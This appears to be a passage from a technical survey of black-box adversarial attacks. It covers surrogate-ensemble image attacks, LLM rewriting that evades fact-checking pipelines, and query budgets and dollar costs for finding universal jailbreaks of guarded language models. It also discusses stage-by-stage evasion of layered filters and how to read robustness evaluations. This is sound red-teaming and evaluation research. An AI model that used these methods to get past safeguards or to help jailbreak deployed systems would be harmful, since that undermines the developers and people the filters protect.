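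Their theorem limits how far the search can fall short of the best change. The limit is proportional to the size of f − f′, whereas without a surrogate it is proportional to the size of f. If f and f′ are equally large and have a similarity of ρ, measured like a cosine, the first size is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the second. A similarity of 0.9 therefore reduces the limit to 45% of its value without a surrogate, but a similarity of 0.3 raises it to 118%, which makes the guarantee weaker than having no surrogate.

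The remedy is to multiply f′ by a coefficient λ that depends on how good the surrogate is. With the best λ, the ratio is √(1 − ρ²), which never exceeds 100%. It is 44% when the similarity ρ is 0.9 and 95% when ρ is 0.3. With this adjustment, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with fewer than 20 queries on average.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can build one from queries, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016. The number of queries per success then falls as the attacker uses the surrogate on more inputs. Their attack on Google's classifier took 800 queries for training, plus one for each picture submitted. That makes 801 queries for a single picture and 1,800 for 1,000 pictures, and the latter is about two per success at the rate they reported.

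The training queries can also use up accounts. If the target flags half of them, the attacker has 400 flagged queries before the first attack, enough to lose about 57 accounts at seven violations each. A surrogate that has learned the wrong boundary also spoils every picture prepared on it, and the attacker discovers this only after training it.

A surrogate trained on a pipeline's final outputs learns the joint decision of all the stages, including the effects of preprocessing, whereas a downloaded classifier resembles one stage at best. But a single network may fit that joint decision poorly. Without stage-level feedback, the attacker can't tell which stage caused a rejection, and so can't train a separate surrogate for each one.

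Adjusting an existing surrogate takes fewer queries than training a new one. Suya and colleagues tuned their local models on labels that the query search had already collected. However, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, judged that such tuning brings only very slight improvements.

Other attackers train a generator in advance and use queries to steer or update it. TREMBA's generator, trained on surrogates, turns 1,568 numbers into a change to the picture, so the attacker searches over those numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values. CGAttack learns from surrogates which changes are likely to work, then keeps part of what it learned and updates the rest with queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many attacks of this type depend on the surrogates' similarity to the target or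 on additional training. A generator trained on unsuitable models may not be able to produce a change that works, in which case more queries won't help.

### Searching over the weights of an ensemble

Cai and colleagues' own attack, BASES, leaves the surrogates as they are and searches over how much each one counts. It gives N surrogates weights w₁, …, w_N that add up to 1. For any set of weights, the attacker uses the surrogates' gradients to look for the change δ within the limit that minimises

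w₁ · L₁(x + δ) + … + w_N · L_N(x + δ),

where Lᵢ is a loss that falls as surrogate i gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker wants.

The search begins with equal weights, such as 25% for each of four surrogates. Suppose the image host's classifier scores the resulting picture 0.62, which is too high to pass. The attacker raises the first surrogate's weight by 0.25 and rescales, which gives weights of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. They also try lowering the original weight by 0.25, which gives zero for the first surrogate and a third for each of the others. They prepare a picture with each set of weights and submit both. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.66, they keep the first set and move on to the next surrogate. Each adjustment takes two queries, and the attack stops as soon as a picture passes.

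With the surrogates, the attack searches over N weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. Cai and colleagues used 20 surrogates, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and ImageNet-style images. The table gives their results for VGG-19, with the number of values each attack searches over and its average number of queries.

| Attack | Values searched | Chosen label: queries | Chosen label: success | Any wrong label: queries | Any wrong label: success |
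|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 7,500 | n/a | almost 0% | 156 | 93.5% |
| ODS | 1,000 | 261 | 49.0% | 38 | 99.9% |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 101 | 89.1% | 14 | 100% |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92 | 89.2% | 2.4 | 99.7% |
| BASES | 20 | 3.0 | 95.9% | 1.2 | 99.8% |

All five attacks use surrogates. P-RGF adds a surrogate's gradient to its random directions, ODS picks directions that change the surrogates' outputs in varied ways, and GFCS follows surrogate gradients and switches to ODS when they fail. BASES changed the top label from Google's commercial image service for 91 of 100 pictures, using 2.9 queries on average and a perturbation limit of 12/255.

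These results were remarkable in 2022, but the research networks attacked had no defenses. The query count also excludes the computation needed to prepare each query, which took about 18 seconds with 20 surrogates and 2.4 seconds with four on the graphics card used.

Queries helped little when any wrong label counted as success. An average of 1.2 queries means that at most one picture in five needed a second query, so at least 80% of the attacks ended with the first picture, which was prepared with equal weights, as in a plain transfer attack. Queries seemed to matter more when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. In a test on 100 pictures, success against VGG-19 rose from 54% at the first query to 96% within 50.

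### TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether query feedback was responsible for results like this. It compared 15 attacks on 11 target models, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same query budget for every attack. The surrogates came from the same network families as the target in some settings and from different families in others. Some targets had defences.

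Brau and colleagues also added a simple baseline that earlier evaluations had lacked. The attacker gives all the surrogates fixed, equal weights and queries the target only to check whether the current image succeeds. This worked better than the strategies that used the target's answers to refine the attack. They wrote in their published abstract that refinement had "little to no" benefit, and on their conference poster that it never improved on the baseline. Success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates, and it fell sharply when these came from different families than the target. None of the attacks solved the problem of defended targets.

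The rise from 54% to 96% does not necessarily contradict this, because it compares one attempt with as many as 50. Besides the change in weights, the attacker gets more chances to succeed. BASES also appears to carry the current perturbation over from one query to the next, so later pictures have gone through more gradient steps on the surrogates. Isolating the effect of reweighting would require a comparison with the same surrogates, attempts and gradient steps but fixed weights.

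Cai and colleagues showed that repeated attempts can succeed even when the target's answers don't guide them. For targets that return only a label, they prepared a sequence of images by running BASES against VGG-19, then submitted these to the real target one at a time until one worked. Nearly all attacks on five of the six targets succeeded. On ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% to 63%.

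Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, used queries in the same way. They altered several objects in a picture together, so that the false labels suited one another, and submitted two to six versions, using the detector's answers to decide when to stop.

The choice of surrogates explains much of the rest, and a larger, better-matched set can be mistaken for a better search method. BASES used 20 surrogates, including close relatives of all three research targets: VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. In Brau and colleagues' list of earlier attacks, GFCS uses four surrogates and most others use three or four. Yang and colleagues achieved a large gain by using 20 surrogates instead of four, without any queries for refinement.

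The geometry of gradients also limits what reweighting can add. Take four surrogates whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another:

| Cosines with the target's gradient | Combined cosine, equal weights | Combined cosine, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Reweighting helps only if some surrogates resemble the target more than others do. Equal weights already work well when all the surrogates are close relatives of the target, and when none are, there is no better surrogate to shift weight towards. A VGG-19 target with a few relatives among 20 surrogates is probably closest to this mixed case, where queries can find the relatives, although an attacker who knew the target's family could have picked similar models by hand.

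TransferBench tests attacks that prepare images on an ensemble of surrogates and refine them with a few queries. Its results don't show that surrogates are useless to a query attack. They are compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that surrogates reduce the number of queries needed in score-based attacks, if most of the attack's success comes from the surrogate and the first few queries add little.

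### Ten queries against fact-checkers

For attacks on text systems, prior knowledge can also come from a language model, which can rephrase a statement in many plausible ways without a surrogate of the target. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to four systems that check political claims. Each system retrieves evidence for a claim and judges the claim against it. The attacker sees only "true" or "false", can't tell which stage failed, and has ten queries per claim.

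Two of the pipelines, ICL and Verifact, combine Google searches with language models. The third is Sonar, a commercial model from Perplexity that searches the web as it answers. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that looks for stored evidence by matching words. Bethany and colleagues drew 500 claims from a collection by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and tried to make the pipelines judge false claims true and true claims false.

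In the full attack, one copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and another revises the first copy's instructions after each failure. A rewrite counts only if it passes two automatic similarity tests, a GPT-4o check that the central assertion is unchanged, and a readability check. In a simpler version, the instructions never change, but the attacker still has ten attempts at the target.

The baselines are four established attacks that replace words or characters. These attacks need a model's probabilities, which the pipelines don't reveal, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a surrogate and tested the resulting text on the pipelines.

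| | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 71.20% | 82.40% | 86.20% | 61.00% |
| Best word-level attack from a surrogate | 3.90% | 2.18% | 1.16% | 26.56% |
| Rewriting, fixed instructions | 20.11% | 35.92% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| Rewriting, revised instructions | 30.35% | 40.34% | 19.95% | 97.02% |
| The same, with a defence | 10.57% | 20.77% | 10.43% | 58.28% |

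The attack rates appear to count only claims that a pipeline had judged correctly before the attack. For example, one word-level attack has a rate of 0.23% on Perplexity, which matches one of the 431 claims Perplexity got right but no whole number of claims out of 500.

The 97.02% for ClaimBuster includes cases where the system found no matching evidence and answered that it had too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. Reworded claims often led to that answer. A claim that received it would get past a platform that blocks only claims judged false, but not one that sends unresolved claims to a person.

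Bethany and colleagues associate resistance to attack with live web search, close links between retrieval and judgement, and high accuracy on ordinary claims. Four systems are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Accuracy also does not track resistance well among the three modern systems, since Verifact was more accurate than ICL before the attack but easier to evade.

Most of the success came without revised instructions. The fixed version achieved 66% of the full attack's success rate on ICL, 73% on Perplexity and 89% on Verifact. TransferBench reports a similar result for images, where repeated attempts with a fixed method account for most of the success. Feedback added 10.24 percentage points on ICL, which is well beyond sampling error, but the 4.42 points it added on Verifact could be chance. Perplexity, the most robust target, gained 5.40 points, less than ICL, which contradicts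 Bethany and colleagues' claim that feedback helped most against the most robust targets.

### Querying or rewriting?

It is tempting to read the gap between 3.90% and 40.34% as the advantage of querying a pipeline over attacking it by transfer. But the two groups differ in the kind of change as well as in access:

| | Word-level changes | Whole-sentence rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared on a surrogate | at most 3.90% on modern systems | not tested |
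| Direct queries to the pipeline | not tested | 14.55% to 40.34% on modern systems |

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is asymmetric, but argue that rewriting explains most of the gap because the version with fixed instructions still reaches 14.55% to 35.92%. This result doesn't establish that, because the fixed version also queries the pipeline directly up to ten times. It isolates the effect of revising the instructions but doesn't separate the effect of direct access from that of rewriting.

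Both missing tests are feasible. Word-level attacks that need only a final label already exist, and an attacker could try them directly on the pipelines with the same ten queries. For the other test, the attacker would prepare rewrites against one pipeline and submit each rewrite once to another. Bethany and colleagues list this kind of transfer as an open question.

The surrogate was also weak: RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, trained to classify claims from their wording alone. It retrieved no evidence, so an attack on it was not optimized to disrupt retrieval or the comparison with evidence, which determine the verdict in the real systems. The word-level attacks were apparently also limited to ten queries to this surrogate, although attackers can query their own model as often as they like. A transfer attack that used a copy of a real fact-checking pipeline and had no such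 limit might do considerably better.

The success rates also don't show how many attempts are rejected for each success. On ICL, the full rewriting attack fails on about 70% of claims after ten attempts each, which is about 23 rejected attempts per success, not counting rejections that come before a success on the same claim. The word-level attack's 3.90% success rate means about 25, if the attacker submits each change once. An attacker who doesn't mind which claims get through would therefore get a similar number of rejections per success from either attack on ICL. On Verifact and Perplexity, rewriting looks better by this measure too.

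An unknown share of the successful rewrites may have changed the meaning of the original claims. People rated 200 pairs of claims to calibrate the similarity tests, but nobody reviewed the rewrites that fooled the pipelines. The rates also come from a single run with GPT-4o, and a newer model might find more evasions in ten attempts.

As a defence, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o restate each incoming claim in plain language, without changing its content, before passing it to the pipeline. This cut the attack's success rate from 30.35% to 10.57% on ICL and by about half on Verifact and Perplexity. The rate on ClaimBuster was still 58.28%, because its search depends on matching words, and simpler wording doesn't fix that. They apparently tested the defence on rewrites prepared against the undefended pipelines, so an attacker who uses the ten queries on the defended system could do better.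 They also don't report accuracy on ordinary claims after simplification, which an operator would have to measure before adopting the defence.

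## Query budgets in tests of language-model safeguards

An attack on a language model has to produce an answer the attacker can use, which is more than the wrong verdict that suffices against a fact-checking pipeline. A guarded model typically has three stages: an input filter reads the user's message, the model itself may refuse, and an output filter reads the answer. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets forbidden help out of such a system.

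*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sorts every prompt by where it ended: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. This shows which stage causes an error. The model alone refused three of 250 harmless prompts. With the filter in place, refusals rose to 27, and the input filter accounted for 24 of them. The grader, which only looked for keywords, had mistaken one of the original three for a refusal when the model had in fact answered a question about pineapples joining political parties.

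### Is the answer any use?

A prompt that passes every stage may still fail because the model misunderstands a disguised request, answers vaguely or answers a different question. Disguises can also make a model less competent. In a test reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right when asked plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two evasion techniques. Defenders can't rely on this loss, since more recent research suggests that it disappears as models become more capable.

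Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) cite that research in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. They count a response as a success only if three automatic graders all pass it. One checks that the response complies with the request, another that it serves the attacker's goal, and the third that it contains at least half of the harmful details listed for that request. On 600 responses labelled by humans, the graders passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

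Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak *universal* if the graders count successes on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Because the graders miss some successes, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach that threshold at the error rates above (0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 0.75). In biology, the graders missed a third of the real successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average. This assumes that misses are equally likely for every jailbreak, which can't be quite right, because the same test found universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in other domains.

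### An equal number of calls

Published success rates for jailbreaks often come from different query budgets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods under the same budget of B calls to the target for each harmful request. Every response the target generates counts as a call, including refusals, blocked answers and any practice runs. Ten answers sampled from one prompt count as ten calls. The attack stops at its first success, and ASR@B is the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds within B calls.

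Suppose an attack succeeds on three of four requests, at calls 1, 3 and 8. Its ASR@5 is 50% and its ASR@10 is 75%. With a budget of ten, it uses (1 + 3 + 8 + 10)/4 = 5.5 calls on average. Counting the failed request as ten calls prevents a method from looking efficient because it fails on the difficult requests, as happened with SimBA-DCT in the image tests.

The ranking of methods depends on both the query budget B and the target model. TAP uses a second language model to revise prompts in light of earlier answers, while Best-of-N sends repeated random variations. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the requests after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. On GPT-4o, however, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, with 85.0% against 54.5%.

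Averaged over five targets, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of requests, a higher rate than six of the seven methods that use an attacking language model. This fits TransferBench's finding that repeated attempts can matter more than clever use of the target's answers. The exception, ReNeLLM, averaged 98.7% and needed only 3.9 calls to the target, but it made many more calls to the attacker's own model. Because a defender can limit calls to the target but not what attackers run on their own computers, He and colleagues report the two kinds of calls separately.

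Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, graded the responses in this comparison, so some of the counted successes may have been unsafe but useless. A second test used a stricter grader and different requests. A set of eight fixed templates had an average success rate of 90.7% in the first test, but in the second its rate was 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer targets probably explain most of the drop, because on the two open models that appeared in both tests, the rate fell only from 89.5% to 86% and from 83.5% to 76%.

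Attacks that use the same number of calls can differ in expense and effort, because the call count leaves out the length and price of each call, the work of writing templates, and any penalty for flagged queries. The measure also doesn't yet cover attacks that develop over a conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar curve from the defender's side. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would withstand 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the curve has to be measured. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in production.

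### Pricing a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues express robustness in dollars. Their attacker has a pool of candidate jailbreaks and tests them in random order until one proves to be universal. To save money, the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Survivors go on to a total of 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is only at 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one at 85%. In simplified notation, the estimate is

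cost = c · [k + s(K − k)] · (V/W) · R.

Here c is the average price of a query, k is the number of screening queries (8), K is the total number of queries in a full test (103), and s is the share of candidates that pass the screen. V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for similarity among working candidates.

Suppose a query costs $0.02, the pool has 1,000 candidates, 10% pass the screen and five would pass both tests. The attacker makes 8 queries for every candidate and 95 more for each one that passes the screen, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate, which costs $0.35. One candidate in 200 works, so the search costs $70 before the correction. Without the screen, every candidate would need all 103 queries, which would cost $2.06 per candidate and about $412 for the search.

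The correction uses the overlap between the techniques in each pair of working candidates, which ranges from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). For five equally reliable candidates with the same overlap ρ between every pair, R = 1 + 4ρ.

| Overlap between working candidates | R | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $70 |
| 0.5 | 3 | $210 |
| 1 | 5 | $350 |

This last step is questionable. An attacker who works through the pool in random order will, on average, find the first of five working candidates just as soon whether or not the five are alike, so $350 is not that attacker's expected cost. The correction makes more sense for comparing defences, because five copies of one idea reveal one weakness, which a developer might fix with a single change.

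In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of publicly known techniques and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The table shows how many jailbreaks were universal in at least one of five domains, and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random: universal | Expert: universal | Cost in biology | Cost in the other four domains |
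|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | over $14,200 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | over $14,200 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are lower because they are the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Changing the settings of the fuller formula changed the dollar amounts a great deal but never the order of the models. Without the screen, for example, the median cost across the five domains rose from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

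The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound for cases in which no candidate worked. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the share that would work is probably no more than about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average, though a lucky attacker could spend less. Because the bound is the same whenever all candidates fail, it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to random search over these techniques. The test left out methods that adapt to the target's answers, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

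The prices also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. A skilled attacker might pay much less for queries, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. With that many working candidates, the main query expense is confirming one, about $2 at the invented price above. The expert's time, which the formula doesn't include, would probably cost more than the queries. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer, not a reusable method, can skip the confirmation.

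The results of a safeguard test can depend heavily on which part of the system it covers, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, but it refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI presents those figures as evidence about the model's own refusals, whereas Timm and colleagues attacked the commercial service, including any filters around the model. The attacks and definitions of success also differed, so the gap between the results doesn't measure how much protection the filters add.

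### Keeping the stages indistinguishable

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested attacks on an open-source pipeline. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time with stage feedback and 33% of the time when prepared on a stand-in pipeline. FAR.AI's summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, recommends that developers give every rejection the same format and response time so that attackers can't defeat the stages one by one.

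Hiding which stage blocked a request is harder with a language model than with an image filter. The model's input and output filters usually return a fixed message, while the model writes refusals in its own words, so a developer would have to replace both with one standard text. Many services also display an answer as the model writes it. If the output filter cuts the answer off halfway, the user can see that the request got past the input filter and the model, and may already have read something harmful. Holding back each answer until the check is complete avoids both problems but makes every user wait.

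The summary also recommends keeping production filters strictly separate from publicly available models. Gmail's router showed the danger of publishing production weights, and a filter fine-tuned from a downloadable model carries a milder form of the same risk. Filters that read the guarded model's internal activity are harder to imitate if that model's weights are secret. Timm and colleagues recommend such filters because they depend on what the model is computing, so changing the wording alone may not evade them.

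### What developers measure

Anthropic, which makes Claude, pays outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results for four successive designs. Testers had eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious failures | Queries by testers | Failures per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
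|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Dividing failures by queries adjusts for the unequal effort, but the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So the improvement is likely but not certain, and the failures are too few to distinguish the last three designs. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. No paid tester found an attack on the third design that answered all eight questions in such detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

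A filter's refusal rate matters as much as its failures, since a filter that rejected everything would never miss an attack. FAR.AI allowed the filters in its own pipeline to reject 15% of harmless inputs, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

Developers also act after a model has answered. OpenAI combines refusals and live classifiers with offline detection of misuse, and keeps a team on call around the clock to respond to new jailbreaks. In a risk report, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response. A jailbreak that cost $100 to find may be worth little if the developer blocks it within days. OpenAI also makes its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. An attacker whose early attempts are noticed may therefore face a stricter system for the rest of the budget. Tests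 that treat every call alike don't account for this change.

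## What each kind of attack proves about robustness

An attack's success rate describes the attack. A host wants to know about its filter, and above all about the robust rate, the share of banned pictures that no permitted change can get through. A success rate puts a ceiling on the robust rate if three premises hold:

1. Every counted evasion is valid, meaning that the picture still shows what the host bans and the filter accepts it.
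2. The attacker ran the attack on the complete filter.
3. The changes stayed within the stated limits.

The robust rate on the tested pictures is at most 100% minus the attack's success rate. A picture is robust only if every permitted change to it fails, so a single change that works shows that the picture isn't robust. This holds whether the attacker found the change by querying, by transfer, by reading the weights or by luck. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about text, that a successful attack is evidence of vulnerability even without any theory behind it.

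### One thousand pictures

Suppose a tester tries both kinds of attack on 1,000 banned pictures. Transfer attacks evade the filter on 350, query attacks on 600, and at least one of the two on 700. So both attacks work on 250 pictures, only querying works on 350, and only transfer works on 100. The query results alone show that the filter is robust on at most 40% of the pictures. Including the 100 pictures on which only transfer works lowers that upper bound to 30%, even though transfer is the weaker attack overall.

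The tester needs a record for each picture to count how many have at least one successful attack. With only the two success rates, that number could be anywhere between 600 and 950, so the tester could safely conclude only that at most 40% of the pictures withstand both attacks.

The true robust rate may be well below 30%, because the other 300 pictures are only those on which these two attacks failed. If a third attack evades the filter on 120 of them, the upper bound drops to 18%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the usual practice in research on image classifiers, which is to run several strong attacks and count a picture as robust if all of them fail. The resulting rate is also an upper bound, for the same reason.

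The 30% also applies only to these 1,000 pictures. If the tester drew them at random from all banned uploads, the ceiling for all banned uploads is about 32%, with 95% confidence, but that ceiling could be anything if the tester picked the pictures by hand.

### Objections to the premises

Validity is the premise that fails most often in tests of language models, where another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that standard tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the sampled answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attack that samples 100 harmless answers "succeeds" 63% of the time. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

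The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If only 80% of the 600 query successes above were genuine, about 480 would remain and the ceiling would rise from 40% to 52%. This is an estimate. For a firm ceiling, someone has to check each evasion, which is feasible for 600 pictures.

(Pictures that the filter accepts unaltered also lower the robust rate, because making no change is always permitted. A tester should list them separately, since the attack can't take credit for them.)

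Eykholt and colleagues object to the second premise. They argue that most attacks in the literature target a model in isolation and give the attacker access that no real system would allow. Their example is a 2023 attack on a model that looks for improper access to patient records, in which a doctor or nurse makes extra requests as cover. With full knowledge of a week's access log, the cover requests always escaped detection, and the request they were meant to hide escaped 77% of the time. With partial knowledge, these rates fell to 25% and 70%. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even 30% of the log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor with 20 patients a day would see about 140 in a week.

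The study still shows that the model can be evaded, but not that a nurse could do it. Researchers should say which of the two they tested. If the image host's tester switched off account bans, the 30% is an upper bound for the filter without bans.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a robustness claim can't be tested unless it states limits on the attack, even though real attackers don't respect them. If a developer claims robustness to changes with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 1.5, an attack with a larger ℓ₂ norm doesn't refute the claim, even if its ℓ∞ norm is small, though it may be useful to know about. Strict limits don't make a successful attack less worrying. An attacker who is free to make larger changes can still make small ones, so a ceiling on robustness found under strict limits also holds under looser ones.

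### Robustness as a function of the budget

A ceiling of 30% after 10,000 queries per picture may be of little interest to a host that bans accounts after seven violations. It would rather know how many pictures withstand an attack with a budget of Q queries. Let N be the number of test pictures and S_A(Q) the number on which attack A succeeds within its first Q queries, counting the submission that passes. Robustness against A at that budget is

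R_A(Q) = 1 − S_A(Q)/N.

The definition has to name an attack or a set of attacks. If it covered every possible attacker with Q queries, it would include one who happens to submit a successful adversarial image on the first query, so the size of the query budget would make no difference.

R_A(Q) can't rise as Q grows, because an attack that succeeds on an image within 100 queries has also succeeded within 1,000. Published curves can still rise in places if researchers run a separate test for each budget, with new random choices or different settings. But an attacker with a large budget can always start by running the version designed for a small one, so the best available attack never gets worse with more queries.

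The table continues the example with invented figures for the smaller budgets. In the last column, the attacker submits the transferred picture first and starts the query attack only if the filter rejects it.

| Budget per picture | Robustness to querying alone | Robustness to transfer, then querying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65% |
| 100 | 88% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 30% |

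A single transferred submission counts as one query (Q = 1), so its 35% success rate is for a budget of 1, while the 60% for querying is for a budget of 10,000. At a budget of 1, transfer succeeds far more often than querying. If the attacker first used 800 queries to train the surrogate, the first transferred picture counts as Q = 801.

Robustness at Q = 1 depends heavily on how much computation the attacker can use, because a transfer attack can run longer on the surrogates and still submit only one picture. In their survey *SoK*, Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks for longer than usual. After the usual 40 iterations, an attack that combines momentum with random resizing had produced a chosen wrong label on under 20% of pictures. With enough iterations, its success rate reached nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 iterations of Admix.

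More computation doesn't always help, however. Against an adversarially trained network, one attack's success rate peaked after about ten rounds. An attacker who submits only one picture can't tell where the peak is, but an attacker with a few spare queries could save pictures from several rounds and try them all.

Robustness also falls as the permitted change gets larger. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises inconsistent reporting, since results are hard to compare when some studies give success at one fixed limit and others give the median size of the change. It favours curves that show accuracy at every limit. Success rates depend on at least the number of queries, the amount of computation and the size of the change, so a single rate describes only one combination of these.

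### Why failure proves so little

An attack with a 5% success rate doesn't show that a filter is 95% robust, because the attack may have failed for reasons unrelated to the filter's strength. Its surrogate may have been unsuitable, as when GHOST used a standard network to attack the robust Swin-L. The gradients may have been misleading, as with the digit classifier that looked far more robust to a gradient attack than to Square Attack. The tester may also have stopped too early. In the table above, 88% of pictures survived 100 queries, more than twice as many as survived 10,000.

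Poor settings are harder to spot. Carlini and colleagues note that developers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so the default settings may work poorly against a new one. They want people who propose a defence to focus on breaking it with *adaptive* attacks, which are designed around its details. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes this process for thirteen published defences. It involves reading how each defence works, forming a hypothesis about why it might fail, and building an attack based on that hypothesis.

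An attack can also fail because the defender kept something secret. Carlini and colleagues accept relying on a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. The scrambling key in front of Gmail's file-type router is easy to replace. The size to which a host shrinks images fails their test because Sitawarin and colleagues could identify it with a few hundred queries.

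Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to catch weak attacks. They plant an adversarial example in the defence and check whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test picture and make many random variants, some with small changes and some with changes of exactly the maximum size ε.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart.
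3. If it does so perfectly, every variant at distance ε is a known adversarial example for the original picture.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network. If it finds nothing, it was too weak to support any claim about the real one.

Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, to make sure that the planted examples aren't trivial to find. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

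Two tests can show that an attack is too weak to evaluate a classifier with a detector in front of it. In the first, the attack must find planted examples that the detector lets through. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test if the detector rarely reacts to anything, so in the second test the attack must find examples that the detector catches. An adequate attack must pass both, but passing doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough, because real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones.

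### Three hundred failures in a row

Statistics can turn failures into a limit, but only on the attack that failed. Suppose a tester runs an attack on 300 randomly drawn pictures, once each, and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack, with these settings, succeeds on at most about 1% of such pictures. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

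Even for this one attack, a 1% success rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker with 300 pictures of their own would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

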